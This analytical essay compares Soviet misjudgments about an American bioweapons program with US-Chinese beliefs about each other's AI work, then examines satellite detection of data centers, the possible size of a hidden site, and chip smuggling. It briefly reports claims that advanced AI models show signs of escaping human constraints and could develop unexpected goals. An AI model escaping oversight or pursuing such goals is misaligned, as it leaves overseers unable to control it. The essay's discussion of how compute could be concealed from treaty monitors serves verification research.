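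Gorbachev was evasive when Margaret Thatcher raised the matter on 8 June. He replied that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in the field, "but not quite in this direction," according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). But he invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. Kelly, a British specialist who took part in all the visits between the three countries, writes that the invitation at first had no conditions. By late 1990 the Soviet side expected return visits. Kelly thinks Moscow wanted them partly for appearances at home, and partly because institute directors would find it easier to admit foreigners if the foreigners had to admit Soviet visitors too. The return visits gave Soviet weapons scientists their first close look at the American sites.

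The Western team went first, in January 1991, and its hosts tried to waste its time. Alibek, who escorted it, says that he told the bus driver not to hurry and that the institutes stocked up on vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, a Biopreparat institute south of Moscow, the director warned the visitors that they might have to spend weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. Alibek had already ordered the institute disinfected, so there was no danger. A scientist then tried to take a flashlight from the leader of the British group, who was using it to examine a dark explosives chamber. Kelly also reports the false quarantine rule and a struggle over access to the chamber, so Alibek's memory of this visit seems sound.

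Alibek had been in charge of concealment since 1988, so when technicians at Fort Detrick answered every question easily during his December visit to the United States, he suspected that they had rehearsed. Staff there had in fact rehearsed, with some of their own managers playing suspicious Soviet visitors. The round building in the GRU photographs held salt for winter roads, which Colonel Nikifor Vasiliev, the leader of the military group, confirmed by tasting it. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles.

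At Dugway, Alibek saw buildings laid out like part of a Soviet weapons plant, but with rusty doors, flaking paint and no animals. Lev Sandakhchiev, the director of the Vector institute, concluded that the Americans were doing nothing there. Vasiliev told Alibek the whole trip was "just eyewash," and Alibek half agreed, thinking the Americans were hiding the evidence better than he had expected. Vasiliev and Alibek treated the lack of evidence as a sign of American skill at hiding it. In the terms of the table, they responded to each empty building by lowering their estimate of how likely the search was to succeed, so they did not have to lower their estimate of how likely it was that a program existed.

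Alibek stopped believing in a secret American program when he visited Pine Bluff. Thick dust covered the floor around the old waste tanks, and a notebook there had last been used in 1973. In a former bomb-filling plant, he found biologists studying how to keep the body from rejecting transplanted organs, and the Soviet scientists talked with them for hours. The officers were annoyed, and one of them stopped the bus to climb a water tower and inspect it.

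Kelly's account supports Alibek's main points about the four sites and the derelict state of Pine Bluff, but adds details that Alibek leaves out. Kelly writes that the Soviet team also saw equipment capable of small-scale production and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick, and working test grids at Dugway, which the Americans had used for defensive work around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Soviet officials therefore claimed that the United States had a "mothballed capability," meaning a program it could restart. Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the active Soviet program. He is probably right, but the claim was easier to defend than Alibek's account suggests, because the Americans had left a good deal of the old equipment in place.

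### How the delegation reported in Moscow

Yuri Kalinin of Biopreparat and Grigory Shcherbakov, its scientific chief, co-wrote a summary that was attached to the delegation's ten-page report. It claimed that the visit had proved the existence of an American program. Shcherbakov had been one of the delegates, and according to Alibek, Kalinin had told him to come back with evidence whatever he saw. Alibek knew of this instruction only from Shcherbakov. If the story is true, Shcherbakov helped carry out the order by co-writing the summary.

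Alibek describes a similar episode from May 1990. He had drafted a decree for Gorbachev's approval that would end Biopreparat's weapons work. It came back with every paragraph intact and a new one at the end that required Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for further production. Kalinin was pleased, because now "everyone gets to do what he wants to do." In both cases, officials kept the original text of an unwelcome document and added a passage that contradicted it. A leader who read only the summary of the American visit would have learned the opposite of what Alibek says the visit showed.

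No one else has confirmed Alibek's account of the summary. Kelly's "mothballed capability" is a weaker claim than proof of a continuing program, but both accounts may be accurate, since officials could have told the Kremlin one thing and foreign diplomats another. The report came too late for the government that had ordered the visit, because Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, the day the delegation returned to Moscow.

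### The Trilateral process

In the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a system of visits. By then the Western governments mainly wanted to know whether Russia had stopped. But the agreement also let the Russians inspect American and British sites, including private ones.

The Americans and British visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they saw signs of the old program, such as large production lines in hardened buildings. They never got into the military laboratories. In early 1994 the Russians visited two Pfizer plants, a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York, and Evans Medical in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer plants, at Vigo in Indiana, had been built to make anthrax weapons during the Second World War, and Kelly says the remains plainly dated from then. The Russians suspected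 Evans Medical, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, of making anthrax.

The choice of companies fits the Russian theory that the work had moved into industry. If the Russians sincerely believed this, they were finally looking where they thought the work was being done. The visits may also have been retaliation, and Kelly thinks they were partly meant to shift attention away from Russia. What the visitors reported to Moscow has not been made public.

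These were also the visits that American industry disliked most. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly counts the company's anger among the reasons that the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the BWC in July 2001. The American government had to use a lot of political capital to test the claim that companies were hiding the program, and the week of visits helped to turn the industry against inspections.

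In April 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their past programs. Russia did not reciprocate, and its presentation that October fell far short of what the two governments had expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also faults Russia but says all three governments lost the will to continue. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which went unanswered.

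### What the West missed

While Soviet officials insisted that a nonexistent American program was real, Western governments did not know how large the Soviet one was. Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s American and British agencies had gathered a large body of intelligence pointing to an offensive Soviet program after 1975. The agencies still could not convince skeptics or get their own leaders to make it a priority.

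Satellite photographs showed buildings but not their purpose. At Obolensk in 1991, the British team leader pointed on a map to the building with the newest explosives chamber. Alibek assumed that the map came from satellite photographs, because Pasechnik could not have known about that building. The West had apparently found it from space, but needed a defector's information and a look inside with a flashlight to learn what it was for. An American member of the team told PBS that intelligence officials had long suspected a program, and that Pasechnik gave substance to the suspicion.

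The dispute over the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk made the evidence harder to use. The National Security Archive traces the disagreement partly to different standards of proof in science and intelligence work. Intelligence analysts have to judge what is most likely from fragments, while scientists expect evidence strong enough to rule out other explanations. The skeptics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, also knew that Washington had recently accused the Soviet side in the wars in Southeast Asia of using a toxin known as "yellow rain," a charge that eventually proved unsubstantiated. That made it reasonable to ask for better evidence about Sverdlovsk, although the Sverdlovsk accusation was correct.

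On 6 October 1989, weeks before Pasechnik defected, a US National Academy of Sciences delegation led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg came to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989) records that the hosts received the delegation at the Shemyakin Institute. This had been Yuri Ovchinnikov's institute, and it had worked on germ weapons. Zilinskas quotes its current director as saying it was one of five in the Soviet Academy chosen to carry out the decrees behind the secret program.

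The reasoning about empty searches applies to the West's mistake too. Western methods had a fairly small chance of proving what a Soviet laboratory was doing, so the lack of proof should have reassured people only slightly. Moscow's mistake served to justify its program, which the West's mistake then allowed to continue for longer. If Western governments had understood the program's scale ten years earlier, they might have forced the 1991 visits much sooner. They might also have faced calls to rebuild the American arsenal, and rebuilding it would have made the Soviet claim true.

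### Which changes were possible at the time

The easiest change would have been a rule that no agency could tell a rival that the United States was secretly doing something the president had renounced. The rule would have needed no Soviet consent and hardly any money, and it would have ended the FBI and Army deception in November 1969 instead of mid-1971. The benefit may have been small, since nobody has traced the deception's effect on Soviet decisions, but after Nixon's order the operation had no obvious purpose that would have justified the risk.

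The United States could also have given the Soviet Union a full account of its old program in 1972 instead of 1994, including which universities and companies had held contracts and when those ended. This would have addressed the suspicion about contractors. The account would have needed some care, because Leitenberg notes that the Pentagon had already published technical details of its germ munitions, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. Honest declarations can also fail by leaving things out. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, cites diplomatic sources who said that the United States had left some of its biodefense work out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange. The New York Times revealed that work in 2001.

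In 1972 the Americans could also have arranged fuller visits, showing the Soviet Union the same sites they opened in 1991 and asking it to send weapons specialists. They should then have invited the visitors back, because a closed laboratory looks most like a working one soon after it closes. Alibek was convinced at Pine Bluff mostly by decay, the dust and the abandoned notebook, and in August 1972 dust had not had time to settle. Repeated visits over several years would have been far more persuasive than a single early one, at least to scientists. Visits to companies would have been harder to arrange, judging by Pfizer's reaction.

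Adding inspections to the BWC was not a realistic option. The Soviet Union would have had to either refuse them or close its own program first, and a government ready to close its program would have had less need to have its belief corrected. Outsiders also could not change how information moved within the Soviet system. Smithson writes that scientists who objected to the program had nowhere to raise their concerns, because censors controlled the press and the parliament approved whatever the party put before it.

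The American changes would therefore have worked mainly on Soviet officials who sincerely believed the claim, and would have done little to sway those who needed it. Kalinin's summary did not stop Yeltsin, who had no career invested in Biopreparat, from banning offensive work in April 1992. But Yeltsin was also under heavy pressure from Washington and London, so his decision does not show that he judged the evidence better than his predecessors had.

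## What do the United States and China believe about each other's AI work?

The Soviets were wrong about a plain fact, whether certain American laboratories and factories were still making germ weapons. Most of what American and Chinese officials believe about each other's AI is less definite. Companies do the best-known work in both countries, and they sell it, publish research on it and boast about it, so neither government doubts that the other country is building powerful AI. The governments are less sure about each other's motives, who is ahead, and whether the other is doing something it has not announced.

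| Subject of the belief | A common American belief about China | A common Chinese belief about the United States | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The Chinese state is racing to match or surpass human intelligence | Washington treats AI as a contest it must win and wants to hold China back | Plentiful on both sides, though mixed about the Chinese state |
| Capability | China is close behind, partly through copying | The United States leads by a shrinking margin | Good, because anyone can test the released models |
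| Secret government projects | Beijing may have a hidden program | Washington may have one, perhaps inside companies | Weak, because open sources could easily miss such a project |

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commissioners used a more demanding definition: systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task."

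The commissioners offered little evidence that China had such a program. They called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That claim covers capability across many fields and could be true even if neither government cared about AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power. His argument would justify an American program whatever China was doing. The Manhattan Project was also an awkward model for the Commission to choose, since it began as a race against a German crash program that never existed.

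American officials have since used the comparison for other purposes. In November 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that applies AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Its stated goal was to speed up science, not to build AGI.

The strongest official statements have been about what losing the AI race would mean. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described one to the journalist Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China reaches superintelligence first, it could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan disagrees with Bessent, so his paraphrase may be stronger than what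 Bessent said. He says nuclear security specialists find the scenario very hard to accept.

An official who holds Bessent's view needs hardly any evidence about China to favor racing. In the earlier worked example, when the loss from being caught without the weapon was 100, the government raced if it saw even a 2 percent chance that its rival was racing. Ordinary doubt about Beijing is enough to make the chance seem at least that high. Someone who shares Sheehan's doubts about the stakes would want much better proof, so two officials could agree on everything in an intelligence report on China and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

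Espionage is a separate American worry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for how the government might run such an effort, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. Parts of the public version are redacted, so outsiders can only partly check the reasoning. If the claim is true, Chinese intelligence would know a good deal about the American laboratories' work, and would be less likely than Soviet intelligence was to believe in an American program that did not exist.

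### Evidence that Beijing wants something else

On 16 April 2026, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services and are not aiming at AGI. The committee had titled the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." Chan's testimony, which Brookings later published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), cited the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, which set out to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

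Chan also compared how much companies in the two countries planned to spend. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Much of that money pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Chan concluded that the United States would have the decisive advantage in a contest that came down to compute and AGI. Chinese companies have instead concentrated on cheaper models, on getting people to use them, and on robots and other machines.

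Sheehan's view is similar. He told Thompson that Xi Jinping, China's leader, sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that Chinese leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. He said people in the United States fit every safety incident and solved mathematics problem into a story about how near AGI is, but China's political leaders have not been drawn to the conclusion that it is near.

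If Sheehan is right, Americans are mirror imaging when they assume that Beijing must be racing to AGI because Washington would be. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that both sides do this. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden leap in software. China has factories but few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse. Each side may therefore expect AI to develop from what it already has, and fail to recognize what the other is building.

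Chan's argument is stronger than one based on official plans alone, because Chinese spending and chip supplies point the same way. Plans can mislead, as when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding the program the treaty banned. But Chan's argument describes priorities, and a government can change its priorities faster than it can build data centers. Chan also noted in testimony that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defense and offense.

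Chan did describe one "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, an effort to make advanced chips without foreign help. He attributed its urgency largely to American policy. The first Trump administration cut the telecommunications company Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders responded with a national effort to replace foreign suppliers in nearly every part of the supply chain. Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI chips rose from about 10 percent or less before 2023 to 41 percent in 2025.

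This is a security dilemma that needs no false belief or secret. American officials reasonably feared that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military, but their export controls gave China a reason to build a chip industry that the United States will find harder to restrict. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" could still mislead American officials, who might picture a crash program for AGI when Chan was talking about chip factories.

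### Chinese laboratories and AI that improves itself

Thompson writes that experts long insisted that neither the Chinese government nor Chinese companies were putting serious money into AGI, and that this certainty weakened in 2026. Much of the new evidence concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does the research that produces a better one. If each generation sped up the research enough, AI could climb rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, an outcome called an intelligence explosion.

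A leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up in self-improving AI as Anthropic, an American company, said its Mythos model was getting closer to that goal. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans," a report that sets out five stages by which AI could come to improve itself without people (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

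Company leaders then said much the same in public. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the laboratory Z.ai, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea." Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, jacquesthibs thinks, but do not yet take superintelligence seriously.

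This evidence is consistent with Chan's testimony, because it concerns companies and he was describing policymakers. He told Congress himself that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. The evidence also comes mostly from people with a commercial interest in sounding ambitious, such as founders speaking to investors, although Liang did not expect the public to hear him. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he takes Chinese companies' AGI ambitions more seriously than most people do, but he describes the companies as fast followers that expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of safety and security and plan to build on the answers.

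By late 2026, the claim that China is pursuing AGI had better support than when the Commission acted on it in 2024, if "China" means some of its leading companies. The American effort may have helped make the claim true. A laboratory that sees a foreign rival approaching self-improving AI has a reason to hurry, and Chow described Chinese developers as hurrying. But the ambition to build AGI also has other sources, and some of it would probably exist even if no American official had ever mentioned a race.

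### The *Qiushi* essay

The best sign that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Chinese political establishment is an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the problems of governing AI internationally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. It appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan has called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

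The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan spends much more space on forged recordings of politicians, attacks on power and water systems, slow international negotiations and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models. It does not propose slowing down. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for intelligence explosion, more loosely as a burst of progress.

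Worrying about an intelligence explosion is also different from planning one. A government that believes in the danger may want agreed limits. It may also conclude that the first country to reach an intelligence explosion will dominate the others, as Bessent reportedly does. Qing Yuan favors agreed limits and says that no country could manage the danger alone. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese officials were thinking about loss of control before the essay appeared, so the essay probably reflects a concern that had been growing for some time.

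Americans reading *Qiushi* could mistake one author's view for official policy, as Soviet officers probably did with Carl Larson's 1970 article. The mistake would be smaller, because the Party controls the journal, which gives the essay real authority. But officials can let a journal publish a concern long before anyone decides what to do about it.

Qing Yuan describes the other side less favorably, accusing unnamed "certain countries" of treating everything in AI as a security matter, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing Yuan's view, this has eroded trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. Qing Yuan treats the export controls as the start of the problem, as parties to a security dilemma usually do with each other's measures, while American officials see them as a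 response to Chinese conduct.

### How Chinese officials and scholars read the renaming

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI." The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026) and left existing legal definitions unchanged in the meantime (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Agencies could therefore end up using the new term for software as simple as a spam filter. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology while critics were calling for limits on it.

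China's Foreign Ministry had already reacted three days earlier, because American officials had used the new term when briefing reporters on a summit between Trump and Xi. A spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation" and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). The ministry had good reason to be polite the day after the summit, so its answer reveals little about what Chinese officials privately concluded.

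Scholars were blunter. In the state newspaper Global Times, a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology noted that a new name could not produce a technical leap (*改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理*, 2026). The researcher argued that the American government wanted the picture of the future that the word "superintelligence" calls up, in which AI is high ground that the country must seize first and anyone who raises its dangers can expect to be accused of holding America back. The article is well informed about American disagreements and more careful than anything in the KGB's briefings to Soviet scientists. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly favored slowing the improvement of frontier models while the White House stresses competition, and it calls this an "AI civil war."

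In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026), a commentary published in mid-October, Mei Yang saw a more elaborate plan. In Mei's reading, Washington is using two terms to separate two problems: "artificial intelligence" for today's industry, which the government wants to speed up, and "super intelligence" for the dangers of future systems, which it will handle later. The order does not fit this theory, since it tells agencies to replace the old term with the new one and leaves no separate label for present-day AI. Robert Jervis observed that governments tend to see other states' behavior as more centralized and coordinated than it is. Mei may be making a similar mistake by reading strategy into what was mainly salesmanship.

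At least one Chinese scholar doubts that the United States has an important lead in AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that heavy American spending had produced few gains outside the technology industry and that a new name would not change this. A government that accepted Jiang's view would feel less pressure to race, even if it thought American leaders were sincere about superintelligence.

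Some Chinese and American writers also describe the gap between the two countries differently. Zhou Li, in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), writes that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing, and cites a model from the Beijing company Moonshot that ranked fourth overall in a comparison of 189. Chan put China's lag at several months or more. Both claims can be true, since a gap can shrink without having closed.

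### The Super Intelligence Force and the question of secret projects

Five days after the renaming, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported this without comment. It also reported that the force's duties include dealing with consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, which a secret weapons project would be unlikely to do.

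A suspicious reader would still notice that an intelligence chief was leading the force. Mei takes the force as a sign that the United States is reorganizing itself for a national strategic effort, and says it somewhat resembles the task groups Chinese leaders use to push several ministries toward one goal. The comparison may be sound, but this sort of comparison can lead to mirror imaging, because a Chinese task group can command ministries and state companies in ways that an American one cannot.

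Zhou thinks the U.S. government is drawing closer to its companies too. He reports that Bessent has been urging leading AI firms to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. But Zhou notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and concludes that the U.S. government is deeply divided over who should control AI.

These public acts give Chinese observers better evidence that Washington regards AI as a national contest than Americans have that Beijing is pursuing AGI. But neither these acts nor the American proposals for a hidden government program are evidence that one exists. The Commission can only make recommendations, and *America's Superintelligence Project* is a proposal. A foreign analyst could easily take such documents for descriptions of work in progress, much as retired Soviet generals cited old Pentagon budget papers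 as proof of a continuing germ weapons program.

In open testimony, Chan describes large state programs for chips and applied AI, but no secret program to build AGI. This is weak evidence that none exists, because open testimony is unlikely to reveal a secret program. It is more useful to ask what evidence would show that claims of a hidden program are false. Soviet officials who suspected American contractors never settled on what that evidence would be. Someone who suspects a program hidden inside OpenAI or Alibaba would face the same difficulty, since both companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy.

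### Who gains from the race argument

Mei argues that American companies adopted the new term partly out of self-interest. A field that the president treats as a national contest can expect more public money, steadier policy and lighter regulation. The Global Times article calls the term an easy way for a company to show political cooperation, and says nobody yet knows whether the companies will give up any real control. Because using the term requires so little of a company, it reveals little about what the company will do.

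American companies had been using the race with China in this way well before the renaming. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI requested relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, warning that China would otherwise gain the advantage. Anthropic advised tightening controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia, whose chip sales those controls restrict, has argued that they weaken the American lead by pushing foreign developers toward Chinese chips. All three cited competition with China, and each asked for something that would help its own business or hold back its rivals.

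Campaign groups also make this argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI, and has spent money against candidates who support state regulation of AI companies.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race can do harm before any race exists, because it makes caution look like a luxury and discourages countries from cooperating. Thompson repeatedly hears this reasoning from people in AI, who say that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. That last claim is a prediction about how China would respond to American restraint, and China's behavior while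 American companies are speeding up is weak evidence for it. If Chorzempa is right that Chinese laboratories are followers, a slowdown by the leaders might slow them somewhat too, but it would also give them time to catch up.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit when their country's leaders expect more American controls, because they gained a large part of their home market after the existing ones. Advocates of an international slowdown have the opposite interest from most of the American companies, and may be too quick to read the *Qiushi* essay as proof that Beijing agrees with them.

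People who gain from warning about a threat can still be right about it. Yuri Ovchinnikov used American progress in genetics to win money for Soviet weapons, and the American lead was real. OpenAI would gain from looser copyright rules whether or not Chinese companies have an advantage in data. This doesn't show that its warning is false, but it does mean the warning should change people's minds less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would warn about China 95 percent of the time if the threat were real and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the threat was 50 percent likely to be real should raise that to only about 51 percent after hearing the warning. Congress would learn more from Chan's spending figures, which it can check, than from another warning.

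Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei's call to slow the improvement of frontier models is better evidence of what he fears than Anthropic's request for export controls, because a slowdown would reduce his company's sales. This evidence is still imperfect, since a rival could reply that a pause binding everyone would benefit a company already near the front of the field.

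## How much of a rival's AI work can be seen from outside?

Outsiders can check some claims about a rival's AI for themselves. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialized chips, a building to hold them, and enough electricity and cooling to keep them running. These are much harder to hide than the fermenters in a germ weapons plant. Once a company releases the model, anyone can test it. Outsiders see far less of the decisions made in between about what to train, how to train it and what to use it for.

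### Data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research group without access to secret intelligence finds and measures AI data centers. The group starts with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then buys satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

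Outsiders can also estimate how much computing goes on inside from the cooling units, because the chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates from manufacturers' specifications how much heat they can remove, and subtracts an allowance for lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with others, they were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures. Epoch then calculates how many chips the estimated power would run and converts the answer into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing.

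The method also works in China, where fewer documents are public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began. The group judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because its cooling tower fans appeared in the images as a colored blur, a sign that they were spinning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with computing equipment estimated at 170 megawatts, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 1991, by contrast, Western governments needed a defector and a site visit to learn what one building at Obolensk was for.

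Some projects become public long before there is anything to photograph. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that may partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Journalists had been reporting on it since the summer, relying on people familiar with the project rather than on DeepSeek.

Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably unlisted rather than hidden, because the group started with the United States and the largest sites, and the many smaller sites add up. Some buildings are also hard to assess from outside. A standard Amazon data center has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

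Epoch AI says it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The group realized that this was far too much for a building of that size and corrected it. An intelligence analyst who already expected to find a giant Chinese program might have been slower to doubt the number.

### How large could a hidden site be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of proposals for monitoring AI agreements, concludes that satellites can usually find a data center that nobody is trying to hide once it uses more than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The review relies on one test, in which a program searched satellite images and found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chiller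 plants, which look odd on a small building. A site of 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

A data center is harder to detect if a government tries to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* says outsiders cannot rule out a hidden data center with computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. The owner could generate power off the grid so that no utility recorded it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. Researchers have also begun to study underwater data centers, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it remains unclear whether anyone could build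 one large enough to train a leading model.

Chinese chips would make a secret site harder to hide because they use more power, and so give off more heat, for the same amount of computing. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.1 kilowatts, roughly 60 percent more than the 130-megawatt estimate implies for an actual H100. A secret Chinese site would therefore be easier to hide if it used smuggled Nvidia chips.

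Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. A second estimate, which multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales, came to about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods include guesses. For example, Epoch's middle value for the share of smuggling that investigators detect was 25 percent, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

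| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smallest site that satellites reliably reveal if nobody hides it | about 10,000 |
| Largest site that a determined government might hide | about 100,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Colossus 2, inferred from the 7 percent comparison | a little over 1 million |

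The smuggled chips would be enough for several hidden sites, but not for one as powerful as Colossus 2, because a site with a million chips would be about as conspicuous as Colossus 2. On these figures, the largest data center that China or the United States could plausibly hide would have less than a tenth of the compute of the largest visible one. The gap is also widening, since the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

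Two trends weaken this conclusion by making AI work easier to hide. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a site of 100,000 chips can do more each year. Developers are also learning to train across separate sites with slower connections between them, which would let a government scatter its chips.

The evidence about chip production is firmer. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The estimate of smuggling could therefore be badly wrong and Nvidia would still make more chips.

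### Testing released models

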